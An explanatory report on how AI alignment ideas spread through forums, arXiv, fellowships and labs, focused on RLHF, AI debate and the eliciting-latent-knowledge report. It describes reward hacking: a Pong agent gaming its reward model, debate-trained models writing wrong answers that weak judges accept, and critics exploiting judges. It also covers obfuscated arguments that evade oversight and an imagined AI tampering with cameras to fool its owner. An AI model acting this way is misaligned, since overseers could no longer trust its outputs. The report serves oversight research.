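# How AI alignment ideas gain or fail to gain followers: forums, papers, fellowships and labs

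## Where alignment research is published, taught and used

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, even when nobody can easily check what the systems are doing. They work in AI companies, nonprofits and universities. Because the field is young, they have not settled on shared methods or a usual place to publish. A researcher with a new result may post it on a web forum, upload it to a preprint server, give it to a newcomer in a mentoring programme as a project, or, inside an AI company, try it on the next model.

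Some ideas that took these routes drew many readers but little further research, while at least one went from student projects into the training of a commercial system. To compare these ideas, it helps to know how the systems work, who controls each route, and what can be counted.

### Language models, activations and probes

Most current alignment research concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets those weights. The developer feeds the network a large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by lowering the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)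 over all positions t. This formula has no term for honesty or helpfulness, and a pretrained model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely.

Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on chosen material. The developer may supply examples of good answers, or score the model's own answers and reinforce the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model that the developer has trained on human comparisons of answers. Fine-tuning makes a text predictor usable as an assistant, and is also a natural stage for a company to apply an alignment idea.

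Activations are the numbers a network computes while turning an input into an output. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. After each layer, a large model has a list of several thousand activations for every token. Researchers can record these lists and change them while the model runs.

A probe is the simplest tool for reading a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. She runs a thousand of each through the model, records the activation vector h at one layer for each statement, and fits a small classifier, p(true) = σ(w·h + b). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and she fits only w and b. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form.

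This result shows less than it seems to, because the model may never use the information the probe finds. The probe may also be detecting something that merely went along with truth in her examples, such as what a typical person would believe. That second problem is a central concern of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Still, the experiment is inexpensive, and anyone can run it on a model whose developer has published the weights, so the idea is easy for strangers to pick up.

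### Two linked forums

LessWrong is a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment and also covers many unrelated subjects. Anyone can open an account and write there. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, largely determines which ones stay visible.

The Alignment Forum, its restricted counterpart, grew out of a narrower site. *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) opened that site for technical discussion of problems on the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that then worked mostly on the mathematical foundations of goal-directed systems. Three years later, Raymond Arnold presented its replacement in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*. He wrote that the old site had become awkward to maintain and hard for newcomers to enter, and that researchers with other approaches had joined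 the field and had no common place to talk. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *AI Alignment Forum*, the beta began on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October.

In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that specialists want to talk to each other without explaining everything, but a field also needs newcomers who can watch, learn and prove themselves. The developers therefore built the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on one database. Every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment, and Alignment Forum members can promote good LessWrong posts and comments to their own site. Each item has two scores, one that combines votes from both sites and one from Alignment Forum members alone. The second was meant to track what technical researchers think.

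One of the first commenters on the beta announcement complained that the site now displayed its status ranking too prominently. Even during the beta, a post's reception depended partly on what else appeared that day. Participants in a MIRI summer fellowship had spent a day writing up their ideas, and when all the posts went online at once, several readers objected that nobody could digest so many and that each would have drawn more discussion if they had been spaced out.

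The fullest statement of the rules is *Welcome & FAQ!*, from 2021. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, but only 50 to 100 people were full members, who could post without review and promote other people's work. Doing very good professional work on alignment was not enough to become a member. Administrators were likely to offer membership only after several members had shown enthusiasm for a person's work. They justified the high bar by members' power to promote work, which makes them something like curators. One administrator said that, in practice, people got in by writing LessWrong comments that members promoted, being already known to the administrators for alignment work, or attending the right event. A commenter warned that a system so reliant on trust could look like an old boys' club.

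Non-members can submit a post directly, and moderators decide within three days, giving at least a sentence of explanation if they refuse. The post is already live on LessWrong and stays there if refused, but it doesn't get the second score or the forum's more select audience. The forum's page *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still has its 2021 text, and comments on it call the reading list outdated, so the membership figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

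The founders also asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, on a scale from 1 (one such post a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical work scored 4.4, new machine learning work 4.2, informal discussion of research methods 4.1, and clearer explanations of existing research 3.7. The sample was tiny and limited to people who had chosen to join a beta, but the scores are consistent with a site where an unfinished argument about how to do the research could be as welcome as a result.

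### arXiv, fellowships and labs

arXiv is the public preprint server on which most machine learning papers first appear. Its moderators check that a submission is a scientific paper on a suitable subject; they do not referee it. Entry has become harder. Until January 2026 an email address at a recognised research institution was enough for a first submission. Now, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, a first-time author needs the endorsement of an established arXiv author in the same field. The reason is volume, much of it machine-written: Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* put submissions in March 2026 above 30,000, a monthly record. Authors who upload unchecked output from a language model now risk a year's suspension, according to the CERN Courier (2026).

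Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Much conceptual alignment writing argues for a way of seeing a problem and reports no experiments, so a moderator could easily class it as a position paper.

Fellowships teach people to do alignment research. In a typical programme, a newcomer spends a few months on a project under an established researcher. MATS, the largest programme covered in this report, pairs fellows with mentors from companies, nonprofits and universities. Organisers and mentors decide who gets in, and mentors usually have a strong say in what the fellows work on. Mentors can therefore have fellows test ideas they have no time to test themselves, while ideas that no mentor takes up are tested only if someone volunteers.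 Mentors who publish on arXiv can also provide the endorsement a first-time author may need to submit a paper there.

The last group is the safety teams at the labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Only these teams can put an idea into their company's products, and the only way to join them is to be hired. They take up an idea when someone inside thinks it is worth the trouble, and the company then has to weigh it against everything else it wants from a training run. The teams publish on arXiv, on the forums and on company websites, but only what the company agrees to release.

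### What the published record contains

*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed count of the early literature, but it is now dated. The team collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, newsletters, interview transcripts and some 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison. They extracted the forum posts used in the analysis on 21 March 2022 and left out event announcements. For arXiv, they started from a bibliography that two other researchers had compiled in 2020 and added papers from other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading.

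Across the two sources, output rose from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. The opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018 probably explains part of that rise, because it gave people a reason to publish notes they might otherwise have shared privately. Most authors had written fewer than five items, while six had written more than 60 each. The researchers sorted the texts into five clusters, and authorship was especially concentrated in the most theoretical one. Of its 988 items, Stuart Armstrong had written 154, Scott Garrabrant 95 and Abram Demski 94. Even allowing for joint work, these three may account for close to a third of the cluster. When so few people write about a topic, outsiders can mistake one person's change of job or interests for the field abandoning an idea.

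Kirchner and colleagues also found that work on theory, human values and AI governance tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on agents and language models on arXiv.

The ratio of three forum posts to one paper is much less reliable. The team noticed that its arXiv numbers fell sharply after 2019 while the forum kept growing, and suspected that the collection was missing papers. To find them, they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that those papers cited, then ran it over arXiv's main AI category. It flagged 4,621 papers. With these included, arXiv grew as fast as the forum, and there were more than two papers for every post. The classifier was only moderately accurate (given one alignment paper and one of the other papers cited, it would rank them correctly about three times in four), so many of the 4,621 may not belong. The balance between the two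 channels therefore depends on how broadly one defines the field, and the hand-built list of 707 papers was based on a narrow definition.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates found through two academic databases and the citations of influential papers. Noisy or unusual data was the risk these papers addressed most often. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh state in their limitations paragraph that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they call central platforms for certain communities. That choice suits their purpose, which was to show how broad safety research is, but it excludes any idea discussed only on the forums, however many people were arguing about it.

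### Whether to move posts to arXiv

That gap is the main argument for also putting forum research on arXiv. Forum users who argued for this in 2022 said that academic search engines index arXiv papers, that newsletters and recommendation tools pick them up, and that visible citations attract more readers. Researchers outside the alignment community also find a paper easier to cite than a post. One commenter who had written evidence summaries for governments and companies reported that the summaries almost never included anything missing from the academic indexes. Another said that his forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it, became an arXiv paper that gathered 7 citations in its first year and about 50 afterwards. The advocates listed the ELK report among the texts that perhaps belonged on arXiv.

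They estimated that converting a forum post for arXiv would take under an hour in easy cases. The comments beneath suggest that easy cases are uncommon. One author had logged 89 hours converting a conceptual post that, by one estimate, had taken less than 20 hours to write. His co-author had spent another 20 to 60 hours on the conversion and was surprised by the total. Some of that time improved the work through better figures, references and added argument, and some went on margins and academic tone. arXiv rejected one researcher's well-regarded analysis of how a small network learns arithmetic, classing it as a blog post, and then rejected a properly typeset version too. Another commenter doubted that converting posts was worth much, since a web search on an AI safety topic already led to the forums, where the text was easier to read.

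Both sides had a point, because they had different readers in mind. Someone who already knows the vocabulary of alignment will find a forum post, but a machine learning researcher who has never heard of LessWrong probably won't. For an idea that needs experiments, that researcher may be the reader who matters. It has also become harder since 2022 to put position papers, the kind of text the forums specialise in, on arXiv, which now requires peer review before it accepts them.

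*An Alignment Journal*, the plan for a new journal, includes a criticism of the forums from people who use them, which is that publication is very fast but only the most popular work gets deep expert review. The journal is meant to fill that gap. Its founders intend to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to print a reviewer's summary with each article. According to *The Alignment Journal*, they were inviting selected authors by September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Authors must post a preprint first, except for kinds of paper that the repositories refuse. Editors will turn away benchmark papers, training techniques judged mainly by performance, and interpretability results without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. If the journal succeeds, it will certify theory, while most experimental work will continue to circulate as it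 does now.

### Attention, follow-up work and adoption

With so many channels, "successful" can mean several things, and the disagreements over particular ideas often come from people measuring different ones.

Attention is visible interest in an idea, in the form of readers, votes, comments or contest entries. It is easy to count on the forums, but the counts are hard to compare. A score of 100 on LessWrong in 2018 came from a different crowd than the same score in 2024, and the combined score mixes votes from specialists with votes from people who enjoyed the prose. The separate Alignment Forum score helps somewhat, but it comes from a small group of voters. Neither score covers the talks, half-public documents and instant messages that Kirchner and colleagues mention as part of how the field communicates, so an idea can be widely discussed within a lab and have only forty votes.

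Follow-up work is later research, by people other than the original authors, that tests, extends or applies the idea. Citation counts are a poor measure of it because many citations are passing mentions, indexes often miss references to forum posts, and a failed replication that nobody writes up produces no citation. An accurate count requires reading the later papers to see how each one used the idea. A fellow who extends her mentor's proposal is a new person but hardly an independent judge of whether it was worth extending, so work by people with no tie to the originator is stronger evidence.

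Adoption means that an AI company uses the idea to train or evaluate a model it releases. Counts of adoption depend almost entirely on what companies disclose, chiefly in research papers and in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. Companies have commercial reasons to keep training methods secret, so a lack of disclosure is weak evidence that an idea went unused. It is also easy to overcount adoption, because safety teams publish many experiments on research models that never reach a customer. A paper on such an experiment is follow-up work at most, even if it comes from the largest lab.

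## Human feedback and debate: two proposals from the same researchers, with different uptake

RLHF is the clearest case of adoption in alignment research. OpenAI was using it on models it sold to customers within five years of the 2017 paper that first showed it working on hard tasks. Eleven months after that paper, two of the same researchers posted a proposal on arXiv for another training method, debate. Researchers have since produced theorems and experiments on debate, but it has hardly been used outside research.

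The two proposals are useful to compare because they have much in common. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers while at OpenAI, and both papers are about training a system when nobody can write down a formula for what it should do. The main difference is that RLHF needs a human judge who can recognise good behaviour when she sees it, while debate is for questions where she can't.

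### Learning a reward from comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the built-in rewards. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The program trained on the reward model's scores while the contractor compared clips of its new behaviour and the reward model learned from the new choices. The reward model made the method affordable because people judged less than 1% of what the program did and the model scored the rest.

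The arithmetic for one comparison is short. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The method turns these totals into a probability that the person prefers A:

P(A) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.73

The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If she picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she picks B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training shifts the weights to raise B's total relative to A's. The team also assumed that contractors answered at random one time in ten. This allowance means that one careless click on a pair whose totals differed by 10 adds about 3 to the loss instead of about 10.

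On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the program to perform almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Results were more mixed on Atari games, where, with 5,500 human comparisons, the program did well on some but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The most memorable result was a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

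Other researchers had been learning rewards from human rankings for years, on much simpler problems, and Christiano and colleagues claimed only to have scaled the idea up. They also ran into an early case of the method's main weakness, which is that a program may optimise a reward model that captures only part of what people want. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

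### From Atari to InstructGPT

Researchers next applied RLHF to language models, though not immediately. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that a prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models, and the team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to summarising text, and by Christiano's account the result seemed ready for production.

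In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large text predictor, to make a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking, with the same loss as in 2017. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the reward model.

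In that last step, a model trained too hard to maximize the score will find answers that the reward model overrates. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, β·log(p_new/p_old), where p_old is the probability that the demonstration-trained model gave to an answer and p_new is the probability that the current model gives it. An answer that has become twice as likely therefore needs a reward-model score at least β·log 2 higher to offset the penalty.

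Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the input, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

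Companies had clear reasons to want this. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which a reader can grade but an automatic test can't. Reinforcement learning for the largest model also took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. At first the tuned models got worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax and warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high one. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss.

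The tuning gave customers a model that followed instructions better, which is a narrower improvement than safety. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests used, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

### The dispute over RLHF's adoption

OpenAI also used RLHF for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The chatbot's success started an argument about whether alignment researchers should have developed the method at all, and Christiano wrote his 2023 post to defend the work. Before 2017, he recalled, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would remain once it worked. He thought the field had to build the basic version before it could study how it fails. Debate would also need a reward learned from expensive human judgments.

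His main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. He wrote that he had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that people working on RLHF had disagreed.

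Christiano answered that the chat format and easy access mattered more than RLHF, that supervised training on good dialogues would have had nearly the same effect, and that somebody would have done RLHF anyway. The two ended up closer on the size of the effect than they began. They agreed that $10 billion might be 2 to 5% of a year's investment in AI. Christiano guessed that the ChatGPT release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. These figures come from a comment thread and aren't based on a model that anyone could check.

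Whether supervised training was really a substitute is easier to answer. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable because it had behaved so badly with users. Another forum user believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would support the critic if true. But this was an outsider's guess about one product. Ouyang and colleagues had better evidence on a related point, because in their tests reinforcement learning beat supervised training on demonstrations.

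A different objection is that RLHF hides problems, because it rewards answers that look good to a person, including answers that are wrong in ways the person can't see. Christiano accepted that such answers exist but denied that avoiding RLHF would help, since developers would patch the visible problems some other way. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of a paper on the method's weaknesses, cites his description of RLHF as a "basic solution". So neither side thinks adoption solved the problem that most worried alignment researchers. RLHF succeeded in getting into products, but its value as a step towards supervising systems that know more than their supervisors depends on whether the next steps, which were supposed to include debate, work.

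### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems against each other in a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. Debates are unnecessary after training, because a system that has learned to win with honest answers can give its answer directly.

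Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge couldn't have listed these considerations herself, but she can weigh each one as it comes up. The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach a point she can settle, and leave out whatever neither wants to contest.

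Debate rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as a claim to test, and supported it with an analogy from the theory of computation in which a fast but limited checking program replaces the human. Without help, the program can decide only easy questions. With evidence from one powerful system, it can also decide questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If two powerful opponents take turns, and the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, it can decide every question in PSPACE, a far larger class that contains all problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

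For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count and asks her to split it the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

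The experiment in the paper was much more modest. The judge was a small network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When one debater argued for the true digit and another for a false one, each revealing three pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels instead of six, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and they searched through possible moves with full access to the judge rather than learning to debate. Irving and colleagues left debates in ordinary language to later work because the language models of 2018 were not good enough.

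Other researchers quickly took up the debate proposal. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses when honesty wins and mentions a separate project from the same year that used debate to train an image classifier.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. He can work this out in the theorem because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate without that assumption by having human debaters argue about physics questions in front of human judges.

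At first the team found tricks it could fix. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so the team made both sides commit to explicit claims. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved earlier in the debate and doesn't know what was said afterwards.

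Barnes and Christiano described a remaining problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. She can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's valid proof. If an argument has a thousand steps and one is wrong, a debate that ends by checking a single step at random will miss the error 999 times out of 1,000.

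Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of its kind. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that these looked just like honest ones. They concluded that debate might only verify arguments that are small relative to the computing power used in training, and that many important decisions don't have such arguments. They ultimately wanted models to tell people everything they know, an aim Christiano pursued by another route in the report on eliciting latent knowledge.

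Since then, theorists have mostly tried to get around this result. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) set out rules under which an honest debater with ordinary computing power can beat a dishonest one with vastly more. The rules didn't solve the case in which breaking a problem into parts creates subproblems too hard for the honest debater. The same three researchers addressed that case in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the hidden flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the protocol as a response to obfuscated arguments.

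The guarantee applies only to sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where a small error in the probabilities doesn't overturn the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee but is still limited to the same class of problems. Other theorists have questioned the value of such guarantees. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should concentrate on what systems can learn through debate, rather than on what a judge can certify, which was the focus of the original analogy. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debate can reach the correct verdict while the choice and framing of true statements in its transcript still influence the judge in other ways.

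### Experiments with human and model judges

In experiments, researchers usually compare debate with a baseline called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. In most versions, the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

In 2022, short debates between people over passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while the debaters could read it and quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after a consultancy with one person (p = 0.04). Debate had no such advantage when AI took the place of people, as judges were right 78% of the time after debate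 and 80% after consultancy. The AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as people did, and about a third of what they quoted in debates was repetition. The AI consultants were also poor at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy safer than it would be with a more capable adviser.

Khan and colleagues had stronger AI debaters argue assigned sides in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate beat consultancy when the judge could not see the passage under discussion, but the advantage shrank when the judge could. The gain is hard to interpret because some of it probably came from debaters quoting text the judge could not see, whereas a judge of advanced AI may have all the documents and still not understand them.

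*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with Zachary Kenton as first author, replaced the human judge with a weaker model and extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again beat consultancy, but whether it beat the judge answering alone depended on the task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

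Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that handicap by letting advisers defend their own answers. One model solved a coding or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues say five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the lack of benefit from further rounds is awkward for a proposal whose theoretical power comes from long exchanges.

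People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 human participants and more than 40 with model judges, all on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The finding in its title seems to conflict with the three successful pairings, but the tasks were quite different. Elasky and colleagues' judges could check code and puzzles, while these judges had to revise beliefs they already held about a specialist subject. The difference between human and model judges matters a great deal for training, because a training run needs far more verdicts than people can supply.

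### Training with debate

All of these experiments used debate to help a judge, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train systems with it. Training is a harder test because it gives the debaters many chances to learn how to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran that test at Google DeepMind on a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes were in her favour, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the baseline, the judge assessed Alice's solution without Bob's criticism.

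Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak, which matters because nobody can tell when to stop training if there is no answer key.

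These results depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, Bob won on almost every problem, including those Alice had solved, because long critiques swayed the judge. The limit fixed this but sometimes prevented Bob from explaining himself properly. Wells and colleagues, another team working at the same time, found that their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. With these judges, lying was not harder than refuting a lie until the experimenters adjusted the rules.

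This is follow-up work at a lab but not adoption, since the run used a research model and mathematics problems with known answers. None of the debate experiments described here trained a model that a company then released, and none of these papers mentions a released model trained with debate. A lab may still have tried it, since companies disclose little about training. A lab might also use only the part that Elasky and colleagues found most useful, a single critic advising a judge, without calling it debate.

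### Researchers who changed employer

Much of debate's history involves a few people who moved between institutions. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal and the protocols of 2023 and 2025. He moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on the doubly-efficient protocol, and then to AISI, which took up debate as a research topic after he arrived. Barnes was at OpenAI when AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, interviewed her about debate, and she had previously been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory and founded the Alignment Research Center. Amodei left to co-found Anthropic, and a collaborator there helped Samuel Bowman write up the debate agenda he presented in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he traced it to the 2018 paper.

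RLHF spread in a similar way at first. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, later led OpenAI's alignment team and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Christiano's critic observed that by the time of ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other leading lab with its own RLHF system, and he didn't count it as independent because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. After ChatGPT, any competitor could see what RLHF did for a product and could become interested without hiring one of its inventors.

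Debate has had no such product, but it doesn't depend entirely on its inventors. Google DeepMind kept working on it after Irving left, and Jonah Brown-Cohen, his co-author on the theory, helped run the 2026 training experiment. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, a small organization that had no part in the original proposal. The theory depends on fewer people, since most later work builds on two protocols that Irving and Brown-Cohen wrote.

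RLHF was also usable earlier. It gave useful results with the models of 2017 and with judgments that contractors could make in a few seconds, while debate needed systems that could argue. Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that he had expected debate to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he had been wrong by a factor of about 100.

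## The report on eliciting latent knowledge and its contest

Paul Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to debate and related proposals, and by 2021 he thought the worst obstacles would remain even if those proposals worked as intended. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he had founded, described the remaining obstacles in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, who wrote the report with Ajeya Cotra.

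ARC published the report as a Google document on 14 December 2021 and linked to it from a short post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In the post, ARC offered to answer questions, however basic or confused, for the rest of the month and mentioned that it was hiring.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many locks, traps and other devices that its owner doesn't know how to operate, so an AI operates them for her. The AI's main part is a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage to come. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted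 video looks good.

A video of the diamond on its pedestal usually means the diamond is safe. But the search selects plans that produce good video, and a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, produces video that is just as good. The owner can't catch this by reading the plan, because many plans are too complicated for her to follow.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors. They also thought it would be bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from one's own security system.

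Christiano and colleagues turned to the predictor instead. Suppose a thief hangs a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. A network that correctly predicts this footage, including the rip, must have computed somewhere that there is a screen. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. They have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list conditions that together make a clear case of it. One is that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact and thereby improves the network's predictions. A successful probe doesn't establish this, since it may find information that the network never uses.

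To get at this information, they add a reporter to the network, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The owner can train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, but not on cases of perfect tampering, because nobody could label those correctly. She hopes that it will also answer honestly when people aren't sure.

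The table has three cases of the kind she could train on, and a fourth that comes up later.

| What happens | What the video shows | What a person believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Diamond is gone | No | No |
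| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo over the lens | Crooked photo of the diamond | Diamond is gone | No | No |
| *After training:* a thief takes it and fakes the camera feed perfectly | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is there | No | Yes |

The last two columns show two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone. Their answers agree on every training case, so they have the same training loss, and the data gives no reason to expect the direct translator, which is the honest one. But if a trick fools the people who label the data in one case out of a thousand, the direct translator is marked wrong on that case and the human simulator isn't, so training favours the human simulator.

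To define more precisely what each reporter computes, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Given the values of the observed variables, the net gives probabilities for the rest. The two nets may have very different variables. The person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator is a function from the predictor's variables to the person's, and in this example it only has to check which points contain diamond. The human simulator copies the video and the actions into the person's net and fills in the rest the way the person would.

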